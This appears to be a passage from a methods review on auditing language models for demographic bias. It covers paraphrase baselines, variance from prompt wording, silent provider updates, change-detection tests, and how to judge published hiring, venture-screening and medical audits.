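| Ranking set | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness test in its own words |
|---|---|---|
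| Transparent audit | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised audit | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The placebo sets compare no demographic groups, so the 74 percent shows that the list suggested the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose themselves, they almost never identified the disguised audit. But identical applications and suspicion of a bias test always occurred together, so the study cannot show which caused the ties. An auditor measuring preferences in rankings therefore needs disguised sets, along with placebo sets to measure false positives.

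### A false effect of wording

Vohra and Ravikiran also repeated part of the hiring test with two paraphrases of the rating instruction. A mistake in how they had matched names with applications made one paraphrase appear at first to create a 0.32-point penalty for Black names.

Suppose an auditor cycles through 12 applications while also cycling through names in the order white, Black, Hispanic, Asian. Because 12 is a multiple of four, the first application always gets a white name and the second always gets a Black one. Comparing the groups therefore means comparing different applications as well as different names.

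In the study, applications given Black names averaged 2.96 under the original instruction, and those given white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the two paraphrases changed the racial gap by only −0.01 and −0.02 points. In a new run with balanced assignment, the changes were +0.01 and −0.01. An auditor can catch unbalanced assignment by comparing the baseline scores of the applications assigned to each group, and should do so for every subset of the data as well as for the full audit.

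### Comparing a demographic change with a paraphrase

Even when every group gets the same cases, changing a demographic signal also changes the text, and a model may react to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping all the gender terms changed 14.9 percent of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 percent, which was not a significant difference. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4 and 6.0 percent, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038).

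Their method resembles the instability floor, with a paraphrase in place of an identical repeat:

1. Make the change under study, such as swapping the patient's gender, and measure the share of the prompt's tokens that it changes.
2. Have another model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same share of tokens without changing the meaning.
3. Run the model under study on the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase, and record the probability of each answer.
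4. For each case, measure how far the swap moved the probabilities from the original, and how far the paraphrase moved them.
5. Subtract the second distance from the first, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

Comparisons need to match the amount of text changed because larger edits change more answers. When the researchers raised the share of paraphrased tokens from 5 to 60 percent, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6 to 14 percent.

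One of their distance measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after a change, and M is their average, it equals

½ × sum of P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ × sum of Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

where the sums run over the possible answers k. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when P and Q have no answers in common. If the probability of a yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is 0.021. A flip rate based on the more likely answer would not register this change at all.

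Yang and colleagues used the method to reanalyse MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. An earlier study had used these data to argue that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice more than human experts' advice. The reanalysis ran 120 tests, combining four edits (swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain phrases and adding colourful language), three yes-or-no questions, two Llama models and five measures of change. After correction, none of the gender tests was significant, and the only five significant results were for colourful language with the smaller model.

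The 120 tests are not independent, because the five measures describe the same 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The five significant tests came from two of those combinations. With only 100 cases, the study could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers add that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too strict. They therefore interpret the result as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of paraphrasing, not as proof that gender has no effect.

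The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller Llama model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

Repeating the identical prompt would have been a weaker check than paraphrasing it. Fourteen of the 24 combinations showed more change than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than the paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, which may account for some of the difference. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) compared rewording with repetition more directly, using statements that express stereotypes. At temperature zero, three equivalent wordings of a question gave inconsistent answers for 10.5 percent of model-statement combinations, compared with 6.3 percent for three identical calls.

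### What flip rates miss

Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias in another test, although it changed very few answers. They gave models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the person's gender changed Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

To measure the direction of the effect, they subtracted the score for "nurse" from the score for "professor" and recorded how much each swap changed the difference. They coded swaps to female as +1 and swaps to male as −1, then regressed the change on this code. The coefficient was highly significant at about −0.5, so a swap to female lowered the relative score for "professor" by about half a point. The score difference had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20 across biographies, so a half-point shift rarely changed the answer. In a borderline case,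 though, the same shift would change the probability by about 12 percentage points.

In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the extra flips for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model were no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the regression still clearly detected the bias. Flip rates are also uninformative when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. On one MedPerturb question, the smaller Llama model answered yes in 99 of 100 cases, which left almost no cases near the boundary between yes and no.

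The Jensen-Shannon divergence detects smaller changes than a flip rate does, but it ignores their direction. Suppose every applicant starts with a 50 percent chance of a yes. Changing the name lowers that chance by 12 points for everyone, while a paraphrase lowers it by 12 points for half the applicants and raises it by 12 points for the rest. The average divergence is the same in both cases, so the test finds nothing unusual about the name, even though only the name change lowers the overall share of yes answers.

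This limits another reanalysis in the same paper. It uses 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, which tests decisions about matters such as loans and housing. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 demographic changes moved the answers significantly more than paraphrasing did. But the significance tests ignored the direction of the changes, so they do not show that paraphrasing would also shift the average that far in one direction.

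Paraphrases can shift an average, though. In a replication of a study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, an old model, 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant after correction, compared with 18 of 28 comparisons between an original prompt and its paraphrase. The paraphrase comparisons tested the average change in the probability of refusing treatment. An auditor should therefore calculate both the average signed effect of paraphrasing and its typical size.

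The risk is smaller when every version of a case comes from the same template and differs only in the name. None of the versions is an unedited original, so a general reaction to edited text should not favour one group.

### Treating wording as a sampled factor

A paraphrase test shows whether a signal changes answers more than an ordinary edit does. An auditor may also want to know how much the measured gap would change under a different but equally reasonable instruction. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, can estimate this by treating the instruction as one of many acceptable wordings and separating its influence from other sources of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply the method to ratings by language models.

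Suppose an auditor writes V templates and sends each of N cases under every template and both signals, with R draws each time. For each case, template and draw, the auditor subtracts the answer under one signal from the answer under the other. These differences vary for four reasons:

- Case: the signal has a larger effect on some cases than on others (variance C).
- Wording: the average gap is larger under some templates than under others (variance T).
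- Interaction: a template changes the gap more for some cases than for others (variance I).
- Repeat: the answers vary when the identical prompts run again (variance W).

The variance of the average gap is then

C/N + T/V + I/(NV) + W/(NVR).

This assumes that the cases and templates are random samples from the cases and wordings the auditor wants to generalise to. T measures only changes in the gap. If a template raises everyone's chance of a yes equally, the increase cancels out because each template appears with both signals.

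The number of repeats, R, appears only in the last term. With a single template, V is 1, so the full wording variance T remains no matter how many repeats or cases the auditor adds.

In the résumé audit with one template, the variance of the race effect across résumés was 0.0366, and the noise from one draw under each name was 0.06. One template is not enough to separate C from I, so this example assumes that C is 0.0266 and I is 0.0100. It also assumes that the average gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so T is 0.0004.

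| Design for 400 résumés | Draws per prompt | Calls | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 1 | 800 | 2.53 points |
| One template | 10 | 8,000 | 2.25 points |
| One template | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.22 points |
| Ten templates, 40 résumés each | 1 | 800 | 1.68 points |
| Ten templates, all 400 résumés in each | 1 | 8,000 | 1.11 points |

Drawing ten outputs from one template takes as many calls as drawing one from each of ten templates, but gives twice the standard error. Even with no extra calls, dividing the résumés at random among ten templates is better than running unlimited repeats of one. Both versions of a résumé must use the same template, or differences between templates will add noise to the gap.

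An auditor with one template cannot estimate T from the data and would report a standard error that is too small. With one draw per prompt, the reported standard error would be 1.55 points, and the 95 percent interval would contain the average gap across wordings only 77 percent of the time. With ten draws, the reported standard error would fall to 1.03 points and coverage to 63 percent, because the extra draws shrink the reported error but remove little of the real uncertainty.

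*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern when models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Intervals based on one judge model and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average across all the judges and wordings only 78 percent of the time.

To estimate T, the auditor calculates the average gap under each template, takes the variance of those averages, and subtracts the part that comes from the interaction and the random draws, which is (I + W/R)/N. In the example, this part is (0.0100 + 0.06)/400 = 0.000175. If the average gaps under the ten templates had a variance of 0.000575, the estimate of T would be 0.0004. Differences between cases do not affect the calculation, because every template uses the same cases. The auditor needs repeated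 draws for at least some prompts to separate I from W. A mixed model can estimate all four variances together.

A few templates give only a rough estimate of T. In an example with artificial data, Kishore used four wordings and estimated a wording variance of 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Before data collection, he recommends preparing six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent.

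Equivalent wordings may differ in things such as instruction order or choice of synonyms, but they must keep the same task, criterion and answer options. In Lukk's study, naming a criterion widened the median gap between people whose hardship had an outside cause and those who had caused their own. The gap was $165 under his original instruction, $280 when he told the models to consider who would benefit most, and $381 when he told them to consider who was most deserving. These are different tasks, so an auditor should report their results separately instead of treating the difference as random variation in wording.

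Omitting a small instruction from a prompt can have a similar effect. Messing tested models on multiple-choice questions with four equivalent prompts. Wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran so long that they were cut off before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 percent.

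The effect of wording varies between tasks. In a test of whether models' replies were safe, Messing attributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance to prompt wording and 43.8 percent to the choice of judge model. In the study by Gan and colleagues, switching between five equivalent questions changed the share of stereotypes that a model endorsed by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. In the same study, collecting 200 responses per model with a single template gave an average error of 10.63 points relative to the full set of 360 templates, while spreading the 200 responses at random over the full set gave an error of 1.86. The templates also varied the task, the model's assigned role and the tone, so wording alone does not explain the improvement.

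If a product always uses the same template, an auditor should use that template too. The audit then measures the gap under that template alone, so the wording term drops out of the formula and the budget is better used on more cases than on more wordings. The result would no longer apply if the company rewrote the template.

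## Dating an audit when the model can change

An audit measures the model as it was on the day the auditor sent the prompts. An employer may rely on the result for months, and in that time the provider may change the model without changing its name.

### What a model identifier leaves open

Some model identifiers are aliases, which a provider points at whichever version it currently recommends. Others name a snapshot, a version that the provider intends to keep fixed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Of the nine providers whose public documents they reviewed, five described a way to call a fixed snapshot, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently meant.

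Even a snapshot doesn't fix the whole system. A provider can keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and still change the safety filter, the default settings, the hidden instructions or the hardware. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. Bugs can also change the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

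The company that hosts the model matters too. Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's own, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls a change in how a provider serves the same model "version drift" and the replacement or removal of the model "product drift". An example of product drift occurred on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

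### Noise within a day and change between days

Repeating a prompt averages out the randomness of the draws, but all the repeats on one day come from the model as it was that day. Suppose an auditor wants to know the average race gap over a year of use, and the gap varies from day to day with variance D. If the auditor tests N résumés on a single day, with R draws under each name, the estimate for those résumés has variance

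D + W/(NR),

where W is again the noise from one draw under each name. In the audit of 400 résumés, W was 0.06. If the gap varies between days with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, one draw per prompt gives a standard error of 2.3 points, and unlimited draws only lower it to 2.0. Dividing the résumés at random among four days spread over the year lowers it to 1.6 with no extra calls, provided that each day's change affects all the résumés alike.

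This formula describes fluctuation around a stable average. It does not account for the provider replacing the model, because answers collected before the replacement contain no information about the new model.

To measure a change, the auditor has to compare two audits. The standard error of the 400-résumé gap was 1.2 points with one draw per prompt, so the difference between two such audits has a standard error of 1.2 × √2 = 1.7 points. The auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 5 points, which is nearly as large as the 6-point gap. Four draws per prompt on both dates would reduce the change detectable at that rate to 2.4 points.

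### A venture-screening audit over 13 months

Facchini had language models act as venture capitalists. Each prompt described a start-up with an AI tool for learning languages, and the model decided whether to invest and how many euros. The prompts varied the founder's university, as well as the founder's gender and origin, which were signalled by names and pronouns. Two genders, six origin groups, three names for each combination, two levels of university prestige and three university countries make 216 versions. Each model answered each version 25 times, which makes 5,400 calls per run.

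The first audit, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. The second, on 14 September 2026, covered six. The third, on 18 and 19 October 2026, covered six models and used five additional pitches. The three audits took 248,400 calls in total.

By the second audit, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it on 14 May 2026 from the service Facchini used. Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May, and Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash on 1 June. OpenAI still served the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but in October it announced that it would shut the snapshot down on 14 January 2027.

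The next table shows how the effects changed for that snapshot. Each figure is a difference in the average amount offered, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The origin effects compare each group with white American founders.

| Effect | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **University** | | | |
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Chinese instead of US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
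| UK instead of US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| **Demographic** | | | |
| Female | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

Facchini's main result concerns the elite-university premium, which shrank by about a fifth in a year but kept the same direction. This premium is not a demographic effect, education is not a protected trait, and Facchini does not call the premium unfair.

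Almost all of the decline came from one pair of universities, Harvard and the University of Utah, where Harvard's advantage fell from €29,269 to €17,629. Oxford's advantage over Sussex stayed near €17,000, and Tsinghua's advantage over the Harbin Institute of Technology stayed below €5,000. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a similar decline for other elite universities.

Whether the changes are statistically significant depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor only wants to know whether the snapshot's outputs for these same prompts have changed, the right unit of analysis is the call. Four of the nine changes were significant by that analysis after correction for multiple testing: those for elite universities, French names and the two university countries. If the auditor wants to generalise to other founders' names, the right unit is the name, of which there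 were 36. No single change was significant when analysed by name, though the nine together were (p = 0.005).

Only the prompts are certain to have stayed the same, because Facchini kept the files and they match byte for byte. The 2025 run did not store the name of the model that answered, so it can only be inferred from the code that made the calls. Each date also has only one run, so the ordinary variation between runs is unknown. The October run offers a rough comparison. The elite premium changed ten times as much over the year as over the following five weeks, while the effect of a female name changed by the same small amount in both periods.

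Results can also change within five weeks under the same snapshot name. Between September and October, the elite premium of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and its female premium from 0.41 to 0.50, although every reply carried the same model name. Both increases were significant even with names as the unit of analysis.

### The successors

Facchini also compared each original model with the one its provider offered in September 2026. The figures for OpenAI's two models come from the same day, but for the other providers, the original model's figures are a year older than its successor's.

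| Provider | Elite gap in euros, old → new | Elite gap in standard deviations | Female gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Google | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
| Mistral | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. Mistral's elite gap fell in euros, but it more than doubled in standard deviations because the new model's offers varied much less. An auditor comparing two dates should therefore report the gap in the original units as well as in standard deviations.

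A model update can also widen the gap in one outcome while narrowing it in another. The old DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so a re-audit that looked only at funded founders would have found an improvement.

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the language-tool pitch. Across all six pitches, it was significant in 33 of 36 model-pitch combinations, and the three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The female premium was also positive in all 16 runs. The origin effects are much less reliable because each group had only six names. Leaving out a single name reversed the sign of at least one origin effect in 13 of the 16 runs.

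Facchini concludes that such biases are shared across the whole class of models and persist, while the evidence from an audit goes out of date when the model is replaced. The data support this conclusion for the elite premium in venture screening, but they don't show that demographic gaps generally persist. The racial gap in hiring that Gao, Jiang and Yan measured reversed between model generations.

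### Notice before a model changes

Facchini reviewed the providers' documents on 29 October 2026.

| Company | Stated notice before retirement | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months |

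OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and the notice periods were in documentation that the companies can edit. Together AI also stated a three-day notice period for redirects, but no company committed to announcing every change in how it serves a model.

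### Detecting a change

Providers may not announce a change to a model, so an auditor has to check for one, most simply by rerunning a fixed set of prompts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade the same 977 Brazilian school essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. The average grade shifted by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Grading the same 20 essays under both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, while detecting the smallest shift would take about 100 essays.

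For a bias audit, the fixed set should include both signals for every case. A new version might return yes 10 points less often under every name without changing the gap between groups. It might also raise one group's rate and lower the other's by the same amount, and the average decision would not reveal that change.

An auditor can also compare the full text of the replies, which may change even when the decisions do not. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies from two sources and counted the positions at which pairs of replies had different characters or tokens. If both sources serve the same model, replies from different sources should differ no more than replies from the same source. Shuffling the source labels gives a p-value, as shuffling names does in a randomisation test. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power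 of 77.4 percent against changes such as adding a watermark or storing the weights with fewer digits.

#### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, needed only a single letter as the prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times, asking for one token and the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest tokens.
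2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability on each date, and take the average absolute difference between the dates.
4. Shuffle the replies between the dates many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

The averaging is necessary because the reported probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. The method works on an unrelated prompt because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, which shifts its answers to almost everything. The method could detect a single step of additional training on one example. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

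The drawback is that log probabilities are often unavailable. An endpoint is one model as served by one company, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at the host Fireworks and zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed the changes, and the researchers counted only large jumps.

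#### Prompts on the border between two answers

The test by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's replies. It uses prompts for which the two highest-scoring tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, small rounding differences decide which one appears, so the reply varies between calls. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, so the same token appears every time.

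To find border prompts, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each and kept those that got different replies. They collected 50 reference replies to each of five border prompts, and later checked each prompt with three new calls. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical replies to one prompt a quarter of the time, so relying on a single prompt would cause frequent false alarms. An unchanged model does this for all five prompts only 0.1 percent of the time, while a model whose ties have all broken does it every time. The researchers therefore averaged the differences between the new and reference replies over the five prompts.

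The test's sensitivity is the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 50 percent is equivalent to guessing. Sensitivity was 90 percent across many kinds of change and 87 percent after a single training step. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

They found at least one border prompt on 73 to 78 percent of 131 endpoints, depending on how much they were willing to spend. The method requires a temperature at or near zero, which some models do not accept, including Claude Fable 5.1 in Facchini's study. It also fails when the provider hides the start of the model's reasoning. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

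Both tests can miss a change that does not affect the first token, such as a filter that acts only on certain topics. They also do not show whether the gap between groups has changed, but an auditor can use them to decide when to measure it again.

### Hosted models, snapshots and downloaded weights

| What the auditor tests | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model under an alias | The name | The model and everything around it |
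| Hosted snapshot | The weights, if the provider keeps its promise | Filters, defaults, hardware and the date of retirement |
| Downloaded weights | Weights, software and settings | Only what the auditor changes |

An audit of downloaded weights is the most repeatable kind, since anyone with the same files, software and hardware can rerun it years later. But the result applies to a company's product only if the product runs the model the same way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released, and 11 gave detectably different answers. In the log-probability study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with public weights.

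An auditor can test whether a host serves the same model as a downloaded copy. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe one such test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The auditor sends each prompt once to the host and many times to the downloaded copy, scores every reply by how likely its tokens are under the downloaded copy, and finds where the host's reply ranks among the copy's replies. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly from lowest to highest. Because the prompts can be ordinary user questions, the host cannot easily recognise them as a test and send them to a better model.

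If a product calls a hosted model, the auditor should test that hosted model, using a snapshot if the product does. Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor can later call the same version. They also found that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, so an auditor may need permission.

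### What an average over several models means

Auditors often test a handful of models and report an average gap. They choose models that are popular or available, so the models are not a random sample. The models also resemble one another. Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the outputs of 13 models and found that models from the same family were more alike than models of the same size. Testing three versions of GPT therefore adds less information than testing three unrelated models.

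Facchini reports an average elite premium of 0.49 over six models and six pitches, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.56. That width matches a calculation that treats the 36 combinations of model and pitch as independent draws. But there are only six models, and their averages range from 0.17 to 0.72. If those six averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, an interval that treated the models as a random sample from a larger population, which nobody has defined, would extend 0.21 on either side, three times as far as the reported interval.

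An average without such an interval can still describe the models tested. The equal-weight average is the gap for an applicant whose file goes to one of the models at random. The average weighted by use is the gap for a typical applicant, and it can have the opposite sign. Suppose one model screens 90 percent of applicants and has a gap of −2 points, and another screens 10 percent and has a gap of +8. The equal-weight average is +3, and the weighted average is −1. An employer who uses only one of the models needs that model's gap.

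### What to record with each answer

An auditor can't return to a past version of a hosted model, so the records have to hold everything a later comparison may need:

- the time of the call, its place in the running order and any failed attempts
- the host, the identifier requested and the model name in the reply
- the server's fingerprint and the token probabilities, where the provider returns them
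- the temperature, seed, reasoning setting and any other options
- the exact prompt and the complete reply.

Facchini had stored the complete replies, which made it possible to recover the decision from all 251 that did not follow the required format. In the October runs of Claude, such replies were nearly three times as common for founders from minority groups as for others, so discarding them would have biased the results.

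### How long an audit counts

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Facchini's audit of 14 September 2025 concerned investment, not hiring, but under the same one-year limit it would still have been current in June 2026. By then, three of the four models it tested were no longer available through the same service.

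The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, and then monitoring throughout the system's lifetime, but it has no comparable one-year rule. These duties do not yet apply to hiring tools. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the date for employment systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

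The Act also does not specify when a changed model needs a new assessment. Abraham and Bucknall point out that AI rules use terms such as "substantial modification" without specifying how much a system's behaviour must change. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model that another company has used to build a high-risk system.

Auditing at a fixed interval is easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check a date. It also catches changes that no one announced or detected, and it requires the auditor to re-examine the applicants, who may have changed even if the model has not. But the interval doesn't depend on when the model changes. A provider may replace the model the day after an audit or keep it unchanged for two years.

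Facchini therefore proposes a new audit whenever a provider announces a model's retirement or redirect, or the server's fingerprint changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a full re-evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change markedly, updated documentation when its answers drift, and public disclosure when the provider changes a component such as a filter.

Triggers for a new audit can fire too often. In the medical study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the fingerprint at one host changed so often that requiring an audit after every new fingerprint would be unworkable there. A daily test at the 5 percent level would raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Providers could also tune a model to keep its answers to known test prompts stable while its other answers changed.

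An auditor can limit both problems by setting a maximum age for the audit and running an inexpensive change test between audits. If the test raises an alarm several days in a row, the auditor reruns a fixed set of cases under both signals. A full audit is then necessary if the gap has changed, or if the interval for the change is too wide to rule out a change that matters. A replacement or redirect requires a full audit even without an alarm.

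## Judging published audits and null results

A reader can judge most published audits by finding six things in the paper:

1. The target quantity, meaning the cases, signals, prompt, settings and model that the reported gap refers to.
2. The independent unit, such as the résumé or the job posting. Ten answers about one résumé still come from one unit.
3. The number of signals per group. With one name per group, the gap may belong to the name.
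4. The repeats. Without identical reruns, nobody can tell how many changed answers are due to chance.
5. The correction for multiple tests, and which tests it covers.
6. The smallest effect the audit could detect. For 80 percent power this is 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.7 times the full width of the 95 percent interval.

Corrections are necessary because the chance of a false finding grows with the number of tests. Even if no model has any bias, 14 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 51 percent chance of producing at least one significant gap. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and counts a gap as significant only if its p-value is below the result. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. With seven tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. Both corrections limit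 the chance of any false finding, which makes them stricter than the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

### Fourteen models and one prompt

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues found a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-associated names with GPT-3.5-turbo. With the 13 later models, it found either no significant gap or a reversed one. These results come from tests that used invented applicants for entry-level jobs, one prompt and a temperature of zero.

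Each of the 6,006 job postings appeared in four pairs of applications, so the posting is the independent unit, and Gao and colleagues used a bootstrap over postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points. This is almost the same as when all 24,024 pairs are treated as independent, so correlation within postings evidently made little difference.

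The bootstrap resamples only postings, so its intervals don't account for how the gap would change with other names or another prompt. The researchers drew many names per group from lists used in field experiments, which is a strength, but the same names recur across postings. If the gap varied between equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of half a point, the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo would widen to between 1.1 and 3.1 points and still exclude zero. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.61 points in favour of Black-associated names has a published interval of 0.35 to 0.87. With the same allowance for wording, that interval would include zero, running from 1.6 points in favour of Black-associated names to 0.4 against them.

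The researchers assumed that a temperature of zero makes each decision deterministic and did not repeat any prompts. The lack of repeats matters most for models with no average gap. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4 percent), more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes split almost evenly, 871 to 904. If its answers are fixed, the names caused all of these changes, helping and hurting about equally often. If identical reruns would also disagree 7.4 percent of the time, the names may have had no effect. Young and Matthews cite a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs of models configured to be deterministic, so repeats would have been worthwhile.

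One result also suggests that conditions may have been less constant than the design assumes. GPT-oss-120b's output was yes for 13 percent of applications in the race comparison and 45 percent in the gender comparison, under the same prompt. The gender comparison used an extended set of profiles, but that seems unlikely to triple the rate. Hosting or settings may have differed, but the paper does not explain the gap.

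After the Bonferroni correction for 14 models, the racial gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were no longer significant, but seven of the later models still favoured Black-associated names. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

The audit was precise enough to make its null results informative. The interval for GPT-5.4-mini's racial gap is 0.69 points wide, so the audit had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about half a point. For this prompt and these names, a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's is very unlikely.

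The evidence for a change between generations is weaker, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias. Their data fit that explanation, but other differences between the models could also have caused the change.

### Pain ratings and opioids

Young and Matthews asked whether models treat patients' pain differently by race or sex. They presented each case with eight patient identities, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups, and compared the other seven with the white man. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others signalled race only through a name. Each comparison used answers to the same case, generated with the same random seed where the provider allowed it.

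Study 1 used four open models and six cases. Study 2 covered 24 configurations of 17 models and ran 17 of those configurations on another 50 cases written by a clinician. In Study 2, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because 672 of the comparisons used only the six cases from Study 1. For these, the researchers averaged the differences within each case and calculated how often random signs would give an overall difference at least as large. Six cases have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of plus and minus signs. Even if all six differences point the same way, two patterns (all plus and all minus) give a difference that large, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/64 = 0.031. A p-value of 0.031 would pass the correction only if more than 860 of the 1,386 p-values were that small. Nearly half of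 the comparisons therefore had almost no chance of being significant, and the useful evidence comes from the other 714.

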